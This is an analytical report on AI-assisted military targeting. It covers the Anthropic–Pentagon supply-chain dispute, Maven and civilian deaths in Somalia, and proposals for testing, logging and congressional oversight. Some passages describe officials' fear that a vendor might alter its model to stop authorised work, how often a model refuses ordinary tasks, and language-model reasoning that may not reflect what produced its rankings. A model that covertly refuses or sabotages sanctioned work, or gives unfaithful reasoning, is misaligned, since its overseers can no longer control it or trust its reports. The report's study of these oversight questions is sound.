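The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best evidence of how far a supplier can restrict the military's use of its product. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The rest of this account comes from *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion by Bot Mutiny, a small news site. Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

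Hegseth announced the designation publicly four days before he made it formal, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Iran war began the day after the announcement, while Claude was still running inside Maven, so the Pentagon entered the war using a model it had just called a security risk.

The Pentagon argues that commanders need reliable software that will carry out any lawful task, and Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority held that officials "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to stop it doing work they considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's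 good intentions but thought them irrelevant because the law concerned the company's actions.

Anthropic replies that it stated its limits openly and that the government punished it for disagreeing. In its petition for a rehearing, it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The dissenting judge also thought that the law's definition of risk did not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

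In August a federal judge in San Francisco had found a parallel designation unlawful. She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. The two rulings are compatible because they concern different legal powers, and the Washington majority said the law it applied did not require a bad motive on the supplier's part.

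Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November 2026 the government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's suit. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. By early December there was no public sign of a decision on rehearing.

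Whoever wins, the dispute has already shown that a contractual limit lasts only as long as the buyer accepts it. A limit that the developer trains into the model can work without the buyer's agreement, but the appeals court treated that as a reason to exclude the supplier. Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions covered software that ranks targets for a human to approve, so the military could use Claude in the Iran campaign without obviously breaching them.

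The Pentagon's fear is also about vendor opacity, since the user could not detect the changes that officials feared. They would have had less reason to fear later changes if the contract had fixed the model's version and barred any update until the buyer had tested it. Those terms would not have removed the restrictions already in Claude, but testing would have shown how often Claude refused ordinary military work. It might still have refused in situations that no test had covered.

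According to MeriTalk, seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October that companies will stop building safeguards if they can be excluded for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes. OpenAI's position partly counts against this prediction. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". OpenAI published this in July, before the appeals ruling, and does not explain in the quoted statement how the limits fit with the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use. It is also unclear whether a ban on automated decisions would cover a target that a person approves in 20 seconds.

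Palantir leaves limits on automation to its customers. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* quotes the company's British defence lead, who said that a human remains involved but that the system adapts to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. In one example from a company representative, the platform sends the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. A buyer that wants a slower process therefore has to specify it.

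### The vendors' strongest reply

Vendors can fairly answer that the alternative to their systems is often worse. A spreadsheet that staff email between headquarters has no access controls and no reliable record of who changed a coordinate. A modern platform can limit each user to what they need and record every edit. Government-built software has a poor record too, as the ageing target database and its overdue replacement show. By contrast, Palantir added a check on target intelligence within months of the Minab strike, and the Army says that its suppliers and staff fixed most of NGC2's known flaws within weeks. Zach Kramer of Anduril told Defense One that his company was "not waiting to create some sort of perfect system" (interview carried by Washington Technology, *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025).

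This is a good argument for buying commercial software, and a force that refused to buy it could easily end up with worse records and slower repairs. But buying it does not reduce the need for testing. Fast repair helps only with faults that someone has noticed, and each repair changes the system that testers approved. The NGC2 memo shows that a platform can go into use before its access controls and logs work, even if its makers know how to build them.

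A buyer can check the claim about audit trails in a day or so. Someone outside the unit picks a dozen target files at random from six months earlier. For each file, the unit's staff try to find out which version of the software was running, which reports it retrieved, what it recommended, and who changed or approved the file. They should do this without the supplier's help, because the supplier may be the party under investigation.

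## Measuring what happened after the strikes

A unit that can reconstruct its old target files knows what the software recommended, but it still has to find out whether the strikes hit the right people and whether the software reduced civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Testing that claim would require comparing similar strikes with and without the system, and no such comparison appears to have been published.

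### How software could reduce harm

The most developed argument that AI could protect civilians is in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a report from the American research organisation CNA. *Leveraging AI* draws on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. One cause of harm was misassociation, which means attaching information to the wrong place. In one incident, a pilot mistook a place with civilians and friendly troops for the location of a reported threat, and attacked it. Software that shows the threat, the troops and the civilians on one map could warn the pilot before an attack like this.

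Software can also compare more sources than an analyst has time to read, and it can show schools and hospitals near a target. Its users say it reduces fatigue and gives them more time for analysis, which could also protect civilians. But a map of protected sites helps only if someone keeps it current, and the time saved goes into checking only if the commander doesn't use it to attack more targets. CNA identified many possible uses for AI but did not measure their effects.

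According to an Inside Story review of Katrina Manson's book, Maven's developers mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and do not seem to have paid much attention to civilian casualties. An article in Lawfare argues that the Defense Department's process for choosing targets is at fault, and that the military already has the tools to reduce harm with AI. If so, the same software could help in one unit and do damage in another, and a comparison of units would have to record each unit's procedure as well as its software.

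### Somalia before and after Maven

The fullest public comparison is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars of alleged American strikes in Somalia, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It compares Airwars' records from the two years before December 2017 with those from the two years after. Manson reports that Maven's vision software arrived that month at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed.

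The first three rows give the figures that Bot Mutiny reports from The Intercept's version. The last row follows from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

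The rise in harm per strike could be due to chance. Based on the fractions in the table, about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with at least 31 of the 153 later ones. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in four.

### Why the figures cannot isolate Maven's effect

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump changed the rules for strikes by declaring parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this replaced a standard requiring near certainty before a strike. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, targets previously had to pose a threat to the United States, but afterwards US Africa Command (AFRICOM) could attack anyone it judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, with less vetting by other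 agencies. The Intercept also reported that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes and that the military used contractors more.

The looser rules covered all of the later period but only about nine months of the earlier one. One would expect looser rules to lead to more strikes and more harm per strike even without new software. Comparing only April to November 2017 with the period after Maven's arrival would hold the written rules constant, but it would leave few earlier strikes to count.

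Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism also linked the civilian toll in other wars to the rules for authorising strikes, after examining 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. That investigation used Airwars' data too, so any mistakes in the Somalia records would affect both.

No one outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, because that information is classified. Manson reported that special operations troops in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms, so some of the 153 later strikes may have had nothing to do with the software.

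The count of earlier strikes is uncertain too. A news report preserved by News Sniffer cites a United Nations analysis that found 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, only 14 of them "US supported". Airwars lists 64 alleged American strikes for nearly the same period. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, and misattribution may explain some of it, since Kenya was also bombing Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns users of Airwars' data about attributing other countries' strikes to the United States.

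Counting only the strikes that AFRICOM admits would create the opposite problem. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) found that AFRICOM had claimed 245 of 329 likely American strikes taken from Airwars' records. Other governments have also helped hide American strikes. A leaked cable showed that Yemen had agreed to take the blame for one in 2009. Analysts could run the Somalia comparison once with every alleged strike and once with only those AFRICOM claimed, to see whether the result holds.

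The death records have also changed over the years. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) put Airwars' minimum for Somalia since 2007 at 71 deaths. The 2026 analysis gives at least 104 for only four of those years. Either new evidence emerged or Airwars changed what it counts. The comparison is fair only if Airwars treated both periods the same way.

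Shabibi acknowledges the other causes, and The Intercept's version calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from so few disclosed cases. He reasonably concludes, more narrowly, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either. If the software had prevented ten deaths while the looser rules caused forty, recorded deaths would still have risen.

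The Israeli army argues that its systems improve precision. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* counters that faster targeting also meant faster killing, though it acknowledges that AI was not the only cause. In Gaza too, the total number of deaths cannot settle the disagreement, because the army reportedly changed its limits on civilian deaths during the same war.

### The vehicle at Barisha

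Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which software reportedly did make a difference. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

A farm worker named Barakat later told NPR that two friends were driving him home from an olive press when helicopters attacked them. He lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. Both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

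The account combines Manson's report of the detection with Barakat's testimony about the attack. It is plausible that Maven detected Barakat's vehicle, but only the military's logs could confirm it.

If the two accounts describe the same vehicle, a test of the vision software would count the detection as a success because the software found a real vehicle. The detection did not show who was inside or where they were going. A better detector can therefore increase civilian harm if it gives a commander more objects to attack without more evidence about them. A useful record would show what else the commander knew and how much time passed between the detection and the order.

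The military may not keep such records in a usable form. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) examines the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi.

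When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. Having no indication means little if nobody can check. Airwars has also reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found none that explored the targeting technology. Nobody could sort even complete harm records by the software used if none of them mentioned it.

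### Battle damage and civilian harm

Two assessments can follow a strike. A battle-damage assessment covers whether the weapon hit and whether the target still works, which analysts can often tell from video and satellite images. A civilian-harm assessment covers whether the attack killed or injured civilians or damaged their property, which may take interviews, hospital records and victims' names to establish. A strike can succeed by the first measure and still be a disaster for civilians, as at Minab, where the missiles hit the building in the target file.

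Video can also mislead the people who count the dead. On 1 April 2018 an American drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, who had accepted a lift in a pickup. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes how a task force watched the pickup and logged each "adult male" who got in or out. The task force mistook the mother and child for one man, and never knew how many people it had killed. The Pentagon's inquiry accepted that a woman and child had died but found that staff had followed standard procedures.

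The standard of proof lowers official counts further. AFRICOM accepts responsibility for deaths only when the evidence shows that it was more likely than not responsible. In October 2026, UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reported that AFRICOM had applied this standard to the reported deaths of 10 to 12 civilians near a southern Somali town in November 2025. AFRICOM confirmed strikes in the area on two days but did not accept responsibility for the deaths or disclose whether it had interviewed any witnesses.

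That standard may be reasonable for a finding about one strike, but it produces an unreliable total. If ten allegations each have a 40 per cent chance of being true, the official count would be zero, although about four are probably true.

Counts of civilian harm can differ greatly. In Iraq and Syria, the American-led coalition admitted 1,437 civilian casualties, while Airwars recorded at least 8,198 deaths. Many of the coalition's admissions began with cases that Airwars had referred. Airwars can count only harm that someone reports, so it can miss deaths in remote areas. Amnesty could investigate only a small part of Somalia in 2019, but it found credible evidence that five strikes there killed 14 civilians.

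### Speed, output and staff

The usual figures for Maven's performance don't measure any of this. Airwars reports that Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that Maven could support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". That is one every 3.6 seconds, but the figure doesn't measure how many were right. The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 is about labour.

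Civilian harm can increase even when accuracy improves. Suppose a unit carries out ten strikes a day and one hits the wrong target. With new software, it carries out forty a day and two hit the wrong target. The error rate has fallen from 10 to 5 per cent, but the number of strikes on wrong targets has doubled. A commander might reply that the extra strikes will shorten the war, which is possible but needs separate evidence. An honest report would give the share of strikes that went wrong, the total number of civilians harmed, and what the additional strikes achieved.

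### The American civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon built an organisation that could have collected such data. Congress required a centre for civilian protection in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. In 2022, Airwars reports, the department adopted a wider action plan meant to reduce deaths and improve reviews. About 200 people once worked on the mission, including roughly 30 at the centre, according to SAN's summary of ProPublica's reporting.

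Former personnel told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated around 90 per cent of the mission, which would leave about 20 people. Most commands kept no more than one adviser. Officials later refilled a handful of posts at Central Command for the Iran campaign. The administration also tried to close the centre but needs Congress to change the law. There appears to be no public staffing figure later than SAN's July 2026 summary.

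*US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. AFRICOM still counts its strikes publicly, and its reply about Jamaame shows that it still assesses some allegations.

These cuts could make targeting look more accurate than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 strikes harm civilians in one year and a full staff confirms 60 per cent of them, or 30. The next year 90 strikes harm civilians, but the remaining staff confirm only 20 per cent, or 18. Recorded incidents would fall by 40 per cent even though real ones rose by 80 per cent. A supplier whose software was introduced between the two years could then cite the official figures as proof that the software works.

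### Data for a fair comparison

The Iran campaign offers almost no comparison group because, according to a commentary by Hudson, Maven supported nearly all of the 13,500 American strikes. Older campaigns are more useful because commands received Maven at different times. Analysts with access to classified records could compare changes in harm at commands that had Maven with changes at commands that did not. They would need the following data.

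| Data | Why the comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| Strikes with and without the system, and what it did in each | Finding a target is a different use from displaying one that analysts already had |
| Rejected nominations, with reasons | Software that helps staff reject bad targets does its best work on strikes that never happen |
| Errors found later, including those caught before an attack | Otherwise the record may contain only the mistakes that became public |
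| Civilian harm, recorded by one method throughout | A change in staff or standard of proof can look like a change in accuracy |
| Type of target, time of day, and the rules in force | Some strikes are more dangerous to civilians whatever software the unit uses |

The last row can reverse a result. Suppose a force uses software mainly against moving vehicles, which are harder to identify than buildings. The numbers in this example are invented.

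| | Vehicle strikes that harmed civilians | Building strikes that harmed civilians | All strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With software | 120 of 800 (15%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 122 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Without software | 40 of 200 (20%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 56 of 1,000 (6%) |

The software appears to double the rate of harm, even though strikes with it were safer against both kinds of target. Software that makes strikes more harmful can just as easily appear safer if a unit uses it mostly on simple targets.

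Analysts can avoid much of this problem by running a trial before any attack. A command could randomly assign half of its listed fixed sites to reviewers who use the software and the other half to reviewers who don't, then have a separate team establish what each site really is. The trial would need about 1,150 sites in each group to detect a fall in wrong target files from 4 to 2 per cent. The separate team would check every site, so nobody would face extra danger because of the group a site was in. The trial would measure the accuracy of target files but not the number of civilians who later die, which also depends on the weapon, the timing and the commander's limits.

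## Oversight from outside the targeting centre

A command could run such a trial with its own staff, but no public rule appears to require it, and the staff would answer to the commander whom the results might embarrass. Outsiders can demand the records, compare units and publish what they find. Various proposals would give this job to the defence ministry, the legislature or international bodies, but most had not been put into practice by early December 2026.

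### A directive for software that recommends targets

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the most detailed plan for the Pentagon in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They want to extend Directive 3000.09, which covers weapon systems, to decision support. Under their plan, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. Units would keep logs, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

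If a log shows only that somebody approved the target, adding that person's name would fix the problem. The Pentagon already accepts the principle that people are responsible for how these systems are used. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official placed responsibility for lawful use on the human operator and the chain of command. The log should also name the commander who wanted 1,000 targets by morning, because otherwise the only person named could easily be a junior officer who approved the file.

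The review rule might not have covered the Minab school. People had created its target record years earlier, and Maven only listed it among the recommended targets, so a unit could argue that AI had not generated it. The House Armed Services Committee's version of this year's defence bill has broader wording. It would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would include a platform that only ranks a list, but the Pentagon would decide what the guidelines required.

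Reviewing every target at every stage takes a lot of time. If 1,000 targets each need 15 minutes at each of four stages (development, nomination, validation and approval), the reviews take 1,000 hours. That is just over four days for the 20 reviewers in the earlier example, who have 240 hours a day between them. A commander can accept fewer targets, or start the reviews weeks before the attack if the targets are fixed sites. Otherwise reviewers will probably have time for little more than a click at each review.

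Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want units to keep the readable reasoning that some language models write before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence than a justification written afterwards, but it can still leave out what produced the answer. That is presumably why they also suggest purchasing standards that require faithful reasoning. A tester can check for such omissions by changing the order of the search results and asking the same question again. If the ranking of targets changes while the stated reasons stay the same, the reasoning is a poor guide to what produced the ranking.

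Nobody appears to have adopted the whole package. According to Small Wars Journal, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write the existing directive into law. That would make it harder for the Pentagon to weaken the directive in the rewrite President Trump ordered in June. But if Congress also copied the directive's exclusion for systems that are not weapons, it would become harder to extend the rules to decision support.

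### Testing, certificates and training

Last year's defence act created a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime, since commands are already using the software.

The same act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well the AI they buy or build performs, including its safety and lawfulness (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*). This is relevant to targeting because intelligence agencies maintain the target database and produced Maven's vision models, although another office runs the Maven platform. Toh calls the framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, now cancelled, which named particular risks and provided for independent reviewers.

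Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes requiring suppliers to demonstrate robustness and explainability before they win a contract, and to list their training data and known failures on a standard form. Before using a vision model over Russia, a buyer could then see that it had been trained on images of Houston. Certification would take suppliers time, and it would not cover later updates or a threshold that a unit lowers during a war.

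The group also wants the law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Legislators should not apply the same minimum to reviews of target files, because the officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions would have met it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. However, Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office has already lost most of its staff, so Congress would also have to fund the testing.

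Almost every proposal includes training. As mentioned earlier, CSET proposes an examination and an AI officer for each unit. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, has urged Congress to provide specialised training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old records, and a briefing on what it does not check could have corrected that expectation. An eight-hour course for all 100,000 Maven users would take 800,000 hours of staff time, or about 400 working years, so the Pentagon should reserve longer courses and examinations for people who accept labels, or nominate or approve targets.

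### Letters, inspectors and a hearing

Members of Congress have mostly written letters, which the Pentagon can decline to answer. In March, House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In a July letter to the Pentagon, 25 senators asked for the "complete and unredacted" investigation.

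An inspector general, a department's internal watchdog, can examine classified records that cannot be obtained by letter. In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate two reported failures (Briseño (2026), *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, reported on their letter on 23 September). One was Minab, and the other, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, was an interdiction operation that the military called off after Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence containing information that AI had allegedly made up.

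The material the senators released does not establish either account. If the second is true, an unsupported statement got through the command's review and into an operation. The unit tests of language models described earlier should measure this kind of error. An inspector could confirm it by comparing the distributed text with the reports the model had retrieved, if the command had logged those reports.

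Inspectors can also find weaknesses before a strike exposes them. A Pentagon inspector general's review from May found that a senior committee on civilian harm had stopped meeting and that funding for a platform to manage civilian-harm data had ended, according to Military Times. Without those data, nobody can compare strikes made with and without the software.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its co-chairs, the Democrat James McGovern and the Republican Chris Smith, hosted it. The official page, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses:

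- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joseph Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston

Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Chapa suggested they focus less on how autonomous a system is and ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. These questions apply to Maven whether or not it legally counts as part of a weapon.

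No witness represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so members had no one to ask for an error rate. The commission also cannot advance legislation. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out questions for members to put directly to defence officials.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Binding rules are most likely to come through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The Senate committee finished its version on 10 June. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House passed its own version 219 to 206 on 22 July, but the Senate failed to open debate because Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to the military action against Iran.

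The Senate committee's text is the more specific of the two. It would require systems to record the data and logic used to select targets, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and let people intervene or take manual control. The records would help anyone investigating a strike. Manual control matters more for a drone than for software that gives advice.

Much depends on which systems the final definition includes. In the text published by the U.S. Congress, a separate Senate bill, S. 4682, applies its human-judgement requirement to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as any autonomous weapon. This wording would probably cover Maven. The strongest law would combine the broad scope of the House committee's wording with the Senate's detailed duties.

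Both versions would also set up a system for reporting AI incidents, and the Senate's would include near misses. The reports could show, for example, that alerts about old records keep getting lost between two databases, before anyone attacks the wrong building. But a programme that counted only software failures might leave out a case like Minab, so the definition of an incident needs to include software that works correctly on wrong data.

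A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand defines an incident more broadly (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). It includes risky behaviour that nobody had previously disclosed to the department, and any incident that the defence secretary decides the department needs to hear about promptly. The second category is useful because it lets the secretary add incidents that the rest of the definition misses, but the secretary may not want to record an embarrassing strike.

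Reporting programmes also depend on people admitting mistakes. If reports rise from 50 to 100 in a year, the software may have become worse, or staff may have become more willing to report. An inspector can tell which by comparing the reports with errors found independently in a random sample of files.

Other proposals would require disclosure about particular strikes. Ansari's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered to the House, would require a report within 60 days on the use of AI in the planning, targeting, execution or evaluation of strikes on Iran between 28 February and 10 June. The report would help to reconstruct that campaign but would provide no measurements of later ones.

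The Senate has also tried to apply pressure through funding. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's bill restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report*, an opinion piece, describes one such provision, which would withhold 75 per cent of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over unredacted civilian-harm investigations. This gives Congress some leverage at almost no cost, but only after the deaths have occurred, and members might receive the reports in secret.

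None of this was law in early December. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune started the procedure for a larger bill that could carry the NDAA and said the text might appear that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, also reported that the text was expected to be released within days.

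*The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (The Legal 500, 2026) lists defence spending, Iran and foreign shipbuilding among the main disputes, but not targeting software. This may mean that the two sides have agreed on the AI sections, or that they don't care enough to fight for them. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. It will be worth checking whether the final act covers software that only recommends targets, and who can waive its requirements.

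### Britain and NATO

British parliamentary scrutiny began earlier but focused on weapons. In 2023, a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, its report on AI in weapon systems. The committee recognised that Parliament can oversee such systems only if it gets enough information about them.

*Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that British forces tried Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, and that its promoters presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. A parliamentary committee could also ask how many of the targets ASGARD proposed were wrong. An exercise is a good time to ask because the testers know where the real targets were.

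NATO's version of Maven is harder to scrutinise because no single parliament oversees the alliance. Each member country's parliament can question its own government about how the country's forces use the system, but may learn little about data or mistakes that come from another member.

### Declarations, the UN and a moratorium

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, though China and Russia had not. It expressly covers decision-support software and the fusion of intelligence, so it is much wider in scope than Directive 3000.09. Under one clause, states should train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

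This clause addresses the problem seen in the experiments, but only through training, which has not yet been shown to help people who review target files. The declaration is not legally binding, and a state can endorse it without measuring its reviewers' errors or letting anyone inspect them.

Human Rights Watch makes a related criticism of the declaration and of the outcome documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), arguing that abstract talk of "responsibility" can obscure duties that states already have. In 2025 the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Dutch government initiated, published a fuller report, *Responsible by Design*. Its approach is to build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start. That could stop a designer from presenting a doubtful casualty estimate as a green light, but it would not keep target records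 current after the system is delivered.

In June 2026, states and other participants held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva under United Nations General Assembly resolution 80/58. The exchanges could shape later talks but, being informal, could not impose rules. In its briefing for them, Human Rights Watch asked for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states had met several conditions, including meaningful human control at a speed and scale that users can cope with. It also asked states to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force.

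A moratorium would stop an army from using a score like Lavender's to decide whom to attack. It would not have corrected the Minab record, although staff working by hand would have had longer to notice the mistake. It could also deprive a force of useful help, such as software that finds buried rockets in photographs. The word "basis" needs a definition, since an officer who reads two reports after Maven has ranked a site can claim that the reports were the basis. No major military power appears to have publicly committed to such a moratorium.

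Human Rights Watch makes another argument that may be easier to put into practice. It says that a force that chooses faster software, and so leaves itself less time for checks, cannot then use a lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This applies directly to Minab, because the United States chose the date and pace of its first strikes on Iran. If states put the argument into their doctrine, a military lawyer could cite it when asking for another day to check targets.

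Treaty proposals mostly concern autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants new binding rules prohibiting those that are unpredictable or designed to attack people. For decision support, it has concentrated on how existing law applies and on giving users time to think. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared the two kinds of system in 2025 because both affect the human role in targeting. Even a worldwide treaty banning autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender, because the IDF says a person decides on every strike.

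### Which failures the proposals would catch

The table compares five proposals with three real cases and the invented warehouse file, whose summary dropped the word "possibly". The judgements assume that people carry out each proposal properly.

| Proposal | Old record (Minab) | Two men in one file (Takhar) | Lower threshold (Lavender) | Lost caveat (warehouse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review at every stage | Only if a reviewer checks the site's current use | Only if a reviewer looks beyond the phone data | Yes, if the rule covers threshold changes | Yes, if the reviewer opens the report |
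| Independent testing before use | Unlikely, unless testers plant old records | Partly, by measuring false merges | Only at thresholds the testers tried | Yes, as an error rate |
| Incident reporting | Yes, if near misses include old data | Only after someone suspects a mistake | Unlikely, because officers chose it | Yes, if someone notices |
| Inspector general's investigation | After the strike | After the strike | Yes, if the unit logged the change | Yes, in the files sampled |
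| Moratorium | No, although slower work might help | No, human analysts made the merge | Yes | Yes |

Takhar is the hardest case for all of these proposals, because the evidence of the mistake lay outside the phone data. A directive could require someone to confirm a target's identity or current use from a source outside the file before approval. None of the proposals states this requirement that plainly, though the IAPS review would allow it.

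### Objections from the people who would have to comply

Defence officials have good reason to keep detailed error rates classified. If an enemy learns that the software misses most tanks in snow, it will move its tanks when it snows. But inspectors general and cleared committee members already handle secrets, so this is not a good argument for withholding the results from them. The Pentagon could also publish one overall figure, such as the share of sampled target files that were wrong, without revealing where the software is weak.

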